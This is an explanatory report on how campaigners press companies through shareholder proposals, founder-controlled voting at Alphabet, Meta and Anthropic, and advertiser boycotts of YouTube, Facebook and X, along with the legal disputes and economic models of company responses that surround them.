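Before its annual meeting, a listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which describes what they will vote on, and a card for voting without attending. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, requires the company to include proposals from shareholders who qualify. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Each may submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words.

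A company can exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds, but it must show that one applies (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8*, 2026). Some grounds are procedural, such as a missed deadline. Campaigners more often run into the "ordinary business" ground, which covers requests about day-to-day management. Companies used it for 42 per cent of the environmental and social proposals they excluded in 2026 (Westcott, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, 2026).

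A company that wants to exclude a proposal must notify the SEC and the proponent 80 days before it files its proxy statement. Until recently, companies usually also asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded the proposal.

### Why most votes do not bind the company

In most American states the law gives the board the job of running the business, and shareholders can't give it orders. Proponents therefore word their proposals as requests, and a board may lawfully ignore even one that wins 90 per cent of the vote. Votes on directors have legal force, so shareholders can punish a board that ignores them, but they seldom do. In 2026 Amazon excluded seven proposals, including one on responsible AI. SOC Investment Group, a union-backed investor group, organised protest votes against the directors it held responsible,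 who still received at least 90 per cent support.

### Private deals

Proponents withdraw many proposals before the vote because the company has agreed to do something. The company avoids a public vote, and the proponent gets a concession that the vote would probably not have won.

In 2026, the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club tried to exclude two shareholder proposals, one on greenhouse gases and one on deforestation. Trillium, an investment firm, threatened to solicit votes itself for its climate proposal and for several other proposals the company would dislike. New York State's pension fund got a court order that put its deforestation proposal on the ballot. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended supporting both proposals. Both investors then withdrew their proposals, and Westcott infers that they had probably reached agreements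 with the company. If the terms of such a deal stay private, outsiders can't tell what the company promised or whether it followed through, so a group should agree to withdraw only if the terms are published.

Proponents withdrew 54 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 132 a year earlier, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). Mishra thinks companies have become less willing to negotiate because they expect these proposals to get few votes. Proxy Preview (2026) explains the fall in filings more optimistically, saying that more companies are reaching agreements before anyone files. Both explanations may be true of different companies, but private agreements leave no record to count, and threatening a vote gives proponents less leverage when they will probably lose badly.

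### What the SEC has changed

In November 2025 SEC staff stopped answering most requests for no-action letters, citing the backlog from a long government shutdown. They still answered requests that relied on state law, but stopped on August 14, 2026 (Keel, May and Pustulka, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A company now decides whether a proposal qualifies, and a proponent who disagrees has to go to court.

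Westcott estimates that companies excluded 22 per cent of proposals in 2026, compared with 24 per cent in 2025. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has cited the steady rate as evidence that staff review was unnecessary. But the overall rate doesn't reflect the change at Amazon, where four of the twelve proposals the company tried to exclude in 2025 still went to a vote. None of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

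Six proponents sued over exclusions during the season. Three companies settled, and the courts ruled for one proponent and against two. Suing is probably too expensive for someone who qualified with $2,000 of stock, though a pension fund can afford it.

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own rules should govern shareholder proposals. If the SEC adopts the change, shareholders who have no right under state law or the company's bylaws to include a proposal in the company's voting materials would generally have to print and distribute their own, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* points out. The SEC also objects that the current rule gives proponents bargaining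 power, so abolishing it would weaken their position in private negotiations with companies.

State law may be more restrictive. Texas lets companies require a shareholder who submits a proposal to own $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the shares, and to solicit holders of at least 67 per cent. Dell adopted that rule after reincorporating there in 2026.

A proposal that isn't on the company's proxy card may get almost no votes, as one result at Amazon suggests. A request for a workers' advisory council on AI received 0.001 per cent of the vote. This was probably the proposal that Westcott says someone made from the floor of that meeting. If so, nearly everyone had voted by proxy before it was made.

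### Support in 2026

Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 24 per cent support in the first half of 2026, and 30 won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). Most of these 30 concerned shareholders' rights, such as how large a majority a decision needs. Environmental and social proposals averaged 9.7 per cent in Mishra's figures, and none won a majority. Few investors support the proposals from conservative groups that oppose companies' climate and diversity policies. Excluding those proposals, the average was 15.2 per cent, slightly more than in 2025.

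The number of proposals fell much more than support for them did. Shareholders had filed 605 environmental and social proposals by mid-2024, 482 by mid-2025 and 275 by mid-2026. The most successful in 2026, a request that the housebuilder NVR report its greenhouse gas emissions, won 47.1 per cent support. Investors prefer modest requests like this, so campaigners must choose between a demand that would change the company's conduct and one that many shareholders will support.

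### Whether proposals change companies

*Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) examined which large American companies publicly answered a questionnaire from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects companies' climate data. Companies were more likely to do so if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or others in their industry. The threat of state regulation had a similar effect. *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) likewise found that companies disclosed more about their climate risks after receiving environmental proposals from shareholders, especially when these came from long-term institutional investors.

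A proposal that loses the vote can therefore still get results. But both studies measure disclosure, not emissions. Naaraayanan and colleagues found that plant pollution fell after investors targeted companies, which is better evidence of a change in the harm itself.

Private engagement, in which an investor writes to managers and meets them, is harder to study because it leaves few public traces. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of one large investor, covering 2,152 engagements with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded, by the investor's own assessment. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change, which fits the theory of how companies respond to campaigns. Over the year after the first contact, shares in companies that agreed returned about 7 per cent more than expected,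 while shares in those that refused showed no clear movement. Agreeing may not have caused the gain, since well-run companies may be both more willing to agree and more likely to prosper. Still, investors can argue that their request may make the company's owners richer, which boycotters cannot.

### Engine No. 1 and Exxon

In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of Exxon's shares, tried to replace four of the oil company's twelve directors. It paid to solicit votes itself, because Rule 14a-8 doesn't cover rival candidates. Exxon had lost more than $22 billion the year before, and Engine No. 1 argued that the company had earned poor returns and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Three of the four candidates won, with votes from some of the largest asset managers and public pension funds.

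Exxon later announced that it aimed to eliminate net emissions from its own operations by 2050, a goal that leaves out the much larger emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investors over a climate proposal and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. It isn't surprising that Exxon kept expanding its oil business, since the new directors had a quarter of the board seats and investors had elected them largely to improve returns.

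By 2026 Exxon's management was winning shareholder votes easily. Shareholders approved a move to Texas with 71.2 per cent of the vote. A proposal for an independent chair got 15.2 per cent, the lowest in the 16 years shareholders had voted on it. The company had also started a programme that lets small investors vote automatically with the board. Engine No. 1 had shown that a tiny shareholder can win board seats when large investors are already unhappy with a company's finances, but those investors did not form a lasting coalition for climate policy.

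### When founders hold most of the votes

Engine No. 1 could win because each Exxon share has one vote. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders and other insiders hold special shares with ten votes each. These make up 6.9 per cent of the shares but carry 58.9 per cent of the votes. At Meta, where insiders hold similar shares, the founder's side has 60.8 per cent of the votes.

If insiders cast a fraction i of all votes and oppose a proposal, and it receives a fraction s overall, then:

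support among outside votes = s / (1 − i)

If insiders cast 60 per cent of the votes, all against a proposal, one that gets 20 per cent has won half of the outside votes (0.20 / 0.40) but still loses by four to one. Even with every outside vote, it would get only 40 per cent. If insiders cast 30 per cent, the proposal would need about 71 per cent of the outside votes to pass.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) applies this method to the company's vote counts. A proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1 per cent of the total vote and an estimated 96 per cent of outside votes. The estimate assumes that insiders voted all their special shares against the proposal. If they left some unused, outside support was lower, so 96 per cent is close to an upper limit.

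Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a repeated proposal if it last won less than 5 per cent of the vote after one attempt, 15 per cent after two or 25 per cent after three or more. At Alphabet, reaching 15 per cent overall requires about 46 per cent of outside votes, and reaching 25 per cent requires about 77 per cent. Alphabet can therefore exclude a proposal that has more outside support than most of those that survive at other companies.

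### The votes on AI

Most AI proposals have asked for a report rather than a change in what the company builds. The table shows results at four companies. The figures for outside shareholders' support at Alphabet come from the same analysis of its vote counts. Those for Meta are the result divided by the 39.2 per cent of votes that outsiders hold. This probably understates their support because some of them don't vote. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote and have no controlling founder.

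| Company and year | Request | Support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | 26% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | 6.9% | 18% |
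| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | No founder control |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | 36% | No founder control |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% | No founder control |

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the proposals on AI data at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Its proposal won three times as large a share of the vote at Microsoft as at Alphabet, but estimated support among outside shareholders was about the same. The votes were 18 months apart and the wording differed, but the votes of Alphabet's founders could explain most of the gap. The proposal fell short of 15 per cent in both of its votes at Alphabet, so the company can exclude it in 2027 if the rule on resubmitted proposals stays in force.

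Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The mix of proposals changed over that period, so the decline does not necessarily mean that investors lost interest. Support for the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and support for the climate request at Amazon fell only from 20.1 to 18.4 per cent.

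Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, and cited the committee when it opposed the proposal on AI oversight. Shareholder pressure may have contributed to the committee's creation, but the vote on the proposal came eight months later.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also owns Class A shares worth about 1.6 per cent of the vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders can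 cast about 61 per cent of the vote (50.1 + 7 × 1.6), much like the insiders at Meta.

Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees get no financial stake from it. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' votes decide the other three seats. A campaign like Engine No. 1's would need the founders' support to win even one seat, and the trust's support to win a majority of the board. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, but mostly in shares without ordinary votes, so pressing them to vote against management would achieve little.

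Anthropic says that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh a public purpose alongside its investors' returns, and KSL describes the structure as a way to keep investor pressure from interfering with that purpose. Protos objects that public shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith, since they can't vote them out. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the point in its filing, which says Class A holders generally can't affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

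The structure would let the company delay a profitable but dangerous model even if investors wanted it released, but it would also let the company release the model even if investors wanted a delay. Which of these matters more depends on the judgement of the founders and trustees, which shareholders cannot correct.

Shareholders can still use a proposal at Anthropic to get attention or an answer from the board, but not soon. Someone who bought $25,000 of stock on the day of the listing would have to hold it until November 2027 before filing a proposal, and by then Rule 14a-8 may no longer exist.

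OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no publicly traded shares as of October 2026, so members of the public could not buy shares and file a proposal. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Selling shares to the public would not by itself change that. The outsiders with the most influence over the foundation have been the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. A campaign aimed at them targets government rather than the company.

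## Pressing through advertisers: campaigns against social media platforms

Meta's advertisers provide nearly all of its revenue and can stop buying ads whenever they like, whereas its shareholders can't outvote its founder. Campaigners therefore press well-known brands to stop advertising on a social media platform until it changes its content moderation, meaning how it decides which posts to remove, hide or label.

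### Why advertisers have more leverage than users

People who use a platform for free have no payments to withhold. They can leave, but they lose touch with everyone who stays, and each departure costs the platform little. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook (now Meta) earned about $40 per user in the United States and Canada. If a million of those users had quit for a month, it would have lost about $13 million, or 0.06 per cent of that quarter's revenue. Many users may not want stricter moderation. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, by Madio and Quinn, cites a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube which found that toxic content increased engagement.

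A large advertiser can withdraw millions of dollars from a platform with one decision and spend the money on television instead. Campaigners can also damage the advertiser's reputation with a screenshot of its advertisement beside a racist post.

A platform with millions of small advertisers is harder to hurt. Campaigners can't threaten the brand of a local plumber few people have heard of, and he may have no other cheap way to find customers. Small advertisers can also take the space that large ones give up, because platforms sell much of it by auction. In a simple version, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose four advertisers bid $10, $9, $8 and $3. The platform gets $9. If the top bidder joins a boycott, the platform still gets $8, but if the top two join, it gets only $3. A boycott does little harm until so many bidders leave that the rest no longer compete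 closely.

### Three advertiser boycotts

| | YouTube, 2017 | Facebook, 2020 | Twitter/X, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Keep advertisements away from extremist videos | Ten changes on hate speech and misinformation | Keep the existing moderation rules |
| Revenue at stake | Perhaps 9% of YouTube's, under 1% of its parent's | At most about 5% of one quarter's | Advertising was about 90% of revenue, and about half of it went |
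| Duration | Weeks for some brands, a year for others | One month, longer for some brands | Years |
| What the platform changed | Stricter rules on which videos carry advertisements, more reviewers | An audit, a civil rights executive, some new bans | Looser moderation, more control over where advertisements appear |
| Whether it lasted | The advertising rules mostly did | Partly, until Meta relaxed its rules in 2025 | The platform never made the concession |

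Advertisers boycotted YouTube without a campaign group leading them. In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known brands were running beside extremist videos, and the British government, AT&T and about 250 other advertisers withdrew. Analysts at the bank Nomura estimated that this could cost YouTube $750 million. YouTube earned $8.15 billion from advertising that year and 37 per cent more the next, so any damage was temporary.

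YouTube gave in because the advertisers' demand was narrow. It could remove the advertisements from a video and leave the video up. By early 2018 it shared advertising revenue only with channels that had at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) credits the advertisers with forcing YouTube to improve its moderation, though terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017 also led ministers to demand action. Advertisers withdrew again in 2019, and *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (2021) reports that YouTube responded with many changes to its rules on content, comments and payments.

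A video that loses its advertising may still have other funding. Madio and Quinn cite research by Andres and colleagues, who found that the stricter rules led creators to put more effort into Patreon, where fans pay them directly. YouTube also weakened some of its rules on content itself in late 2024, when it told moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos that they considered to be in the public interest.

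### What the Facebook boycott cost

In June 2020 a coalition including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, two American civil rights groups, launched the Stop Hate for Profit campaign. The coalition asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July, and more than 1,000 joined, including Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks.

Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, so about one in 9,000 took part. Its 100 largest advertisers provided 16 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter. If all 100 had stopped spending for a month, Facebook would have lost about 5 per cent of a quarter's revenue (0.16 ÷ 3).

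Most advertisers kept buying ads on Facebook. Pathmatics, an advertising analytics company, estimated that nine of the top 100 advertisers formally joined the boycott, and that those nine spent about $0.5 million in the first 29 days of July, down from $26.2 million a year earlier. The difference is less than 0.4 per cent of the $7.1 billion that Facebook earned from advertising in an average month that quarter. Pathmatics may have missed some spending, and its estimate leaves out smaller participants, but the loss would have to be many times larger to matter much.

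Facebook's revenue rose from $18.7 billion in the second quarter to $21.5 billion in the third, when the boycott took place, and $28.1 billion in the fourth. The third-quarter figure was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. Revenue might still have grown slightly faster without the boycott, because the pandemic had moved a lot of shopping online.

The boycott briefly hurt Facebook's share price. The shares fell 8.3 per cent on June 26, the day Unilever joined, which cut the company's value by $56 billion, but they recovered within two weeks. As King found with consumer boycotts, the publicity seems to have done more harm than the lost sales. But investors couldn't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, who told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough".

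Facebook still made some changes. It agreed to an outside audit of its protections for advertisers, hired a vice-president for civil rights and, in October, banned Holocaust denial. The boycott probably helped, but Facebook had commissioned its own civil rights review in 2018, and the approaching presidential election added to the pressure. In January 2025, long after the campaign had stopped costing it money, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

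### Why Twitter lost more and conceded less

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Civil rights groups asked its largest advertisers to leave if he weakened moderation. When he dismissed half the staff a week later, they called for a complete pause in advertising. Twitter was much more exposed to a boycott than Facebook because it relied mainly on large brands. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. X Corp.'s *Plaintiff X Corporation's Response to Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a court filing, describes how the ad auction deepened the losses because prices fell sharply as demand dropped across the market.

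Yet Musk refused to give advertisers the assurances they wanted and told those who had left to "go f--- themselves", according to Social Media Today's *X loses lawsuit alleging advertisers' boycott was politically motivated*. He had taken the company private, so no public shareholders could object, and he was rich enough to bear the losses. In Baron and Diermeier's terms he was recalcitrant, so a larger threat would probably not have moved him. Some large advertisers, including Amazon and Apple, were spending more on X again by early 2025, when Musk was working for President Trump, although he had not restored the old rules.

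### When advertiser pressure leads to more moderation

Madio and Quinn model a platform that earns all its money from advertising and chooses both its price and how much "unsafe" content to remove. Such content is legal but may embarrass advertisers. Removing it makes the platform safer for brands, but may drive away users who enjoy it, which leaves advertisers with a smaller audience. In the simplified version of the model, and for a given price, stricter moderation attracts more advertisers only if

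λ > r × φ

Here λ is the harm that unsafe content does to an advertiser's reputation, r is what an advertiser earns from reaching a user, and φ is how much users like the content. If users dislike it, φ is negative and moderation always attracts advertisers. If users like it enough, the platform removes nothing. A campaign that embarrasses advertisers raises λ, but it has no effect on moderation until λ passes this threshold.

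Beyond the threshold, the effect of pressure depends on the cost of moderation. Suppose that users are indifferent to unsafe content and that the other values are those in Madio and Quinn's charts. When moderation is cheap, the platform removes 23, 39 and 57 per cent of the unsafe content as λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. When moderation costs two and a half times as much, more pressure can lead to less moderation. The platform removes 9, 13 and 12 per cent at the same values of λ, and only 8 per cent when λ reaches 0.7. At that point the advertising revenue that moderation could win back no longer justifies the expense, so the platform cuts its prices instead.

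X's advertising prices and moderation both declined, as in the model's expensive case, but the model assumes an owner who maximises profit, and Musk said he was defending free speech. The model fits Facebook only loosely, because it gives every advertiser the same λ, whereas a local shop risks much less than Unilever. It also leaves out YouTube's solution of moving advertisements away from unsafe content, since advertisers in the model suffer from unsafe content anywhere on the platform, not only beside their own advertisements. This omission matters to campaigners because a platform that can satisfy advertisers by moving their advertisements has less reason to reduce the harm.

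Pressure can also lead a platform to remove more content than would be best for society. Madio and Quinn find that this may happen when advertisers have a lot to lose and users hardly care. Platforms tend to moderate less when they compete harder for users, which would make a campaign against any one of them more difficult.

### X's lawsuit and the end of GARM

In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to write common standards for what content advertisers should avoid. In September 2020, two months after the Facebook boycott, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with GARM to adopt shared definitions of harmful content. Shared standards gave advertisers a clear demand to make of platforms, but exposed them to the same kind of legal attack that the soy traders faced.

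In August 2024 X sued the WFA and several of its members under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that X alleged at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in late 2022 and dozens more cut their spending. X's most useful evidence was an email in which Ørsted, a Danish energy company, told GARM that it had stopped advertising because of GARM's recommendations. The WFA replied that its standards were voluntary, and the advertisers said that X had shown no agreement between them.

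X's lawsuit led the WFA to close GARM within days, long before a judge considered the claims. The WFA said the allegations had drained its resources.

On March 26, 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case. She held that even if the advertisers had agreed to boycott X, they would not have violated antitrust law on the facts X alleged, because they had not acted to help a rival platform take over the market or tried to stop anyone else from buying space on X. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reports that the same federal court in Texas dismissed a similar suit by Rumble, a video platform, but left Rumble free to sue again.

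X appealed, then settled with the WFA in July. The WFA promised not to revive GARM or create anything like it (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026). X continued its appeal against ten advertisers, and the Justice Department supported X in August. In November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands asked the court to uphold the dismissal. They argued that X had simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Perlman, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, 2026).

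### The conditions on advertising agencies

Most large advertisers buy space through agencies, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, has also restricted. In June 2025 it attached conditions on political boycotts to its approval of Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a rival agency, Interpublic. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out the terms, which last ten years. Omnicom may not steer clients' money towards or away from a publisher because of its political or ideological viewpoint, or use lists that exclude publishers on those grounds. A client can still decide for itself where Omnicom places its advertising.

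The FTC approved the final order that September and added a monitor to check compliance. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* notes that the final version also covers viewpoints about whether news reporting is true. An agency that advises clients to avoid a site because it publishes falsehoods may therefore break the order. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* objects that the FTC ignored the ways the merger was more likely to reduce competition.

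In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of conspiring to impose common "brand safety" standards. All three settled, and WPP neither admitted nor denied the charge. Havas settled later that year, so FTC orders now cover all six agency groups that had been the largest. Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether their conduct was illegal.

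### Protest or collusion

Defenders of joint boycotts can cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*. In that 1982 case, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also makes the economic argument that nobody gained improperly when advertisers left X, and that the advertisers didn't use their economic power to force anyone else to join.

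Critics reply that advertisers are businesses that compete with one another, and that *Claiborne* doesn't protect competitors who combine to get better terms. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government paid them more. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, relies partly on that case to argue that buyers who bargain together directly harm the seller, whether or not one of its rivals benefits. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, argues that ad agencies acting together avoid the costs each would face if it alone refused to place ads with a publisher, while publishers lose revenue and readers lose the publishers' work.

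The advertisers' commercial motives help both sides. A company that leaves X to protect its brand looks less like a protester, which weakens its claim to First Amendment protection. But the same motive gives each company a reason to leave on its own, which makes an agreement harder to prove. Boyle didn't need to decide the free-speech question. The American Antitrust Institute, which took neither side in the appeal, argues that X described the right kind of injury and that Boyle confused this issue with the separate one of whether the boycott harmed competition.

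The strength of X's claim depends partly on whether GARM's members had to promise to withdraw together, as X alleges and the WFA denies. If advertisers just read the same news and each made the same choice, the claim is weaker than its supporters suggest. Campaigners can reduce the legal risk by approaching each advertiser separately, letting it set its own standard, and not passing messages between competitors. But an advertiser that withdraws on its own gives up an audience its rivals can still reach. Campaigners also have to persuade the advertisers themselves, because Omnicom can no longer avoid a publisher for its politics unless a client tells it to.

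## Reading the company's response

When advertisers boycotted them, YouTube changed its rules and X sued. Most responses are harder to interpret. A company may agree to part of a demand, announce an unrelated donation, or start working with a friendlier group. Campaigners then have to decide whether to suspend the campaign, and a wrong guess can waste months of pressure.

| Response | How to recognise it | What it suggests |
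|---|---|---|
| Full concession | The company publicly accepts the act, the date and the coverage that the group demanded, and agrees to publish evidence | The group can stop the campaign and start checking follow-through |
| Partial concession | The promise has no date, states a "preference", or covers only part of the business | The company wants the campaign to end and may do no more once it does |
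| Publicity about unrelated good works | Press releases about charity or the environment increase, and none mentions the campaign | The company feels threatened, but may not concede |
| Partnership with a milder group | The company announces a joint project with a group that hasn't attacked it | The threat may be working, but the milder group will negotiate the terms |
| Silence | The company makes no statement and its publicity doesn't change | It may feel safe, or it may be changing quietly |
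| Lawsuit | The company accuses the group of defamation, conspiracy or interfering with its business | It expects to gain more from fighting than from settling |
| Appeal to political allies | Politicians or regulators attack the demand, or companies that have accepted it | Companies that have already conceded may withdraw |

The predictions in the last column are based on theory and individual cases, not measured odds. A company can respond in several ways at once.

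Whether a concession is full or partial depends on who made the demand. The office-supplies chain Staples stopped buying from Asia Pulp & Paper, a company accused of deforestation in Indonesia, and started buying again after the supplier pledged to preserve forests. Greenpeace agreed to help monitor the pledge, but the Rainforest Action Network criticised Staples and protested at its stores. A group should therefore compare a company's announcement with the demand the group itself published, rather than rely on another group's verdict.

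### Good works that don't mention the boycott

*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studies how companies defend their image without answering their critics. It covers 221 cases in which a boycott targeted a listed American company between 1990 and 2005. McDonnell and King counted each company's press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before and after the boycott was announced. They paired each company with one of similar size and reputation that had issued a similar number of these releases but faced no boycott.

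The boycotted companies went from an average of 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the comparison companies fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4. In their main model, McDonnell and King estimate that a boycott raised the number by about 58 per cent, after allowing for each company's other press releases. None of the releases issued after a boycott mentioned it. They were no longer than the earlier ones, and the companies were no more likely to announce a donation or to give more money.

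Companies issued more of these releases when the boycott received more press coverage, by about 12 per cent for each additional article, so an increase is a sign that the company has noticed the campaign. But McDonnell and King didn't test whether companies that advertised their good works were less likely to concede. They also argue that the good works are real and that repeating them can change a company's character. Even so, the good works may not address the campaign's complaint, as when a company whose suppliers pollute a river gives money to a school.

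A company's response also depends on how many such releases it issued before the boycott. Among companies too obscure for *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies, one that had issued none had less than a 1 per cent chance of issuing four or more afterwards, while one that had issued ten had a chance of nearly 70 per cent. For highly ranked companies the chance rose less, from 8 per cent to just over 50. McDonnell and King think that admired companies with a long record of good works already feel protected. Silence from such a company may therefore be a sign of confidence, while an obscure company may be silent because it has no one who writes such releases. Campaigners need to know what a company normally publishes to interpret a change.

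### Why a company works with a milder group

Some campaign groups prefer to help companies change. The Environmental Defense Fund began working with Walmart on its environmental record in 2005 and opened an office in the retailer's home town two years later. These groups can offer a company expertise and a better reputation. They may also shield it from more aggressive groups, which find it harder to attack a company that a respected environmental group has endorsed.

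*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models a market in which a confrontational group threatens companies and a cooperative group offers to work with them. Some companies care only about profit, while others already accept some social responsibility. The more harm the confrontational group threatens, the harder companies compete to work with the cooperative one.

In the model, which companies each group chooses depends on the size of the threat. If the companies would refuse the confrontational group's demand, the cooperative group chooses a responsible company and the confrontational group campaigns against a profit-maximising one. If the threat is strong enough to make every company give in, the cooperative group has no reason to prefer either kind. Companies are therefore sorted this way whenever a campaign is visible. This makes partnerships look better than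 they are, because a company that behaves well during a partnership may have behaved well before it.

The extended version of the model in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* shows how much the threat is worth to the cooperative group. Two companies compete for one partnership by offering to change their practices at a cost of x. The chosen company also gains a reward r from the endorsement, so it ends up with r − x. The other company suffers harm h from a campaign and ends up with −h. If neither company has an advantage, each keeps raising its offer until the two outcomes are equal:

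r − x = −h, so x = r + h

If the endorsement is worth $20 and the campaign would cost $30, each company offers $50 for the partnership. Without the confrontational group, it would offer only $20. The chosen company still bears the cost of activism, because it pays $50 for an endorsement worth $20 and ends up $30 worse off.

When the threats differ, each company's offer rises by two-thirds of any increase in the threat to itself and one-third of any increase in the threat to its rival. The threat to the rival matters because it makes the rival bid more. A campaign against one company can therefore improve the deal a milder group gets from the other, even if the campaigners never mention that other company.

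The cooperative group therefore has a reason to help pay for the confrontational one. In this model, it should pay half the campaign's cost if it cares equally about both groups' results, and less if it cares only about its own. In practice, a donor can do this by funding both groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund, though the grants alone don't show that it chose them for this reason.

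### Testing the effect of a more extreme group

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect a more extreme group has on a moderate group's success. The more extreme group may help the moderates by posing a threat that gives them more bargaining power, as in Baron's model, or by making them look more reasonable in comparison.

Baron, Neale and Rao mainly studied the bargaining effect, in an online experiment on internet privacy with 837 usable responses. Each participant took the role of one of two companies or one of two campaign groups. Both companies could track internet users for advertisers, but one already had a basic privacy policy. The cooperative group would endorse one company, and the confrontational group would attack the other. The researchers then combined the participants' choices in simulated games.

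The companies' offers averaged $8 to $14 below what the theory predicts. They rose with the threat, but this is weak evidence for the radical flank effect. The instructions included tables of what each choice would pay, and the researchers excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the threat grew, so the experiment could hardly have found the opposite.

The campaigners' choices are more informative. Of those playing the cooperative group, 69 per cent chose the company that already had a privacy policy, although the computer had drawn both companies' offers from the same range. When participants playing the confrontational group could set a different budget for each target, they spent about $12 against the company with the policy and $21 against the other. This fits Baron's prediction about partners. Real boycotters tend to target admired companies instead, but probably because this brings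 publicity, which had no value in the experiment.

About two-thirds of the participants playing the cooperative group gave money to the confrontational one (50 per cent gave $10 and 17 per cent gave $20). A $10 gift raised the threatened harm from $30 to $45, so it could pay for itself through better offers. Participants' views of how extreme either group was made little difference to what they gave.

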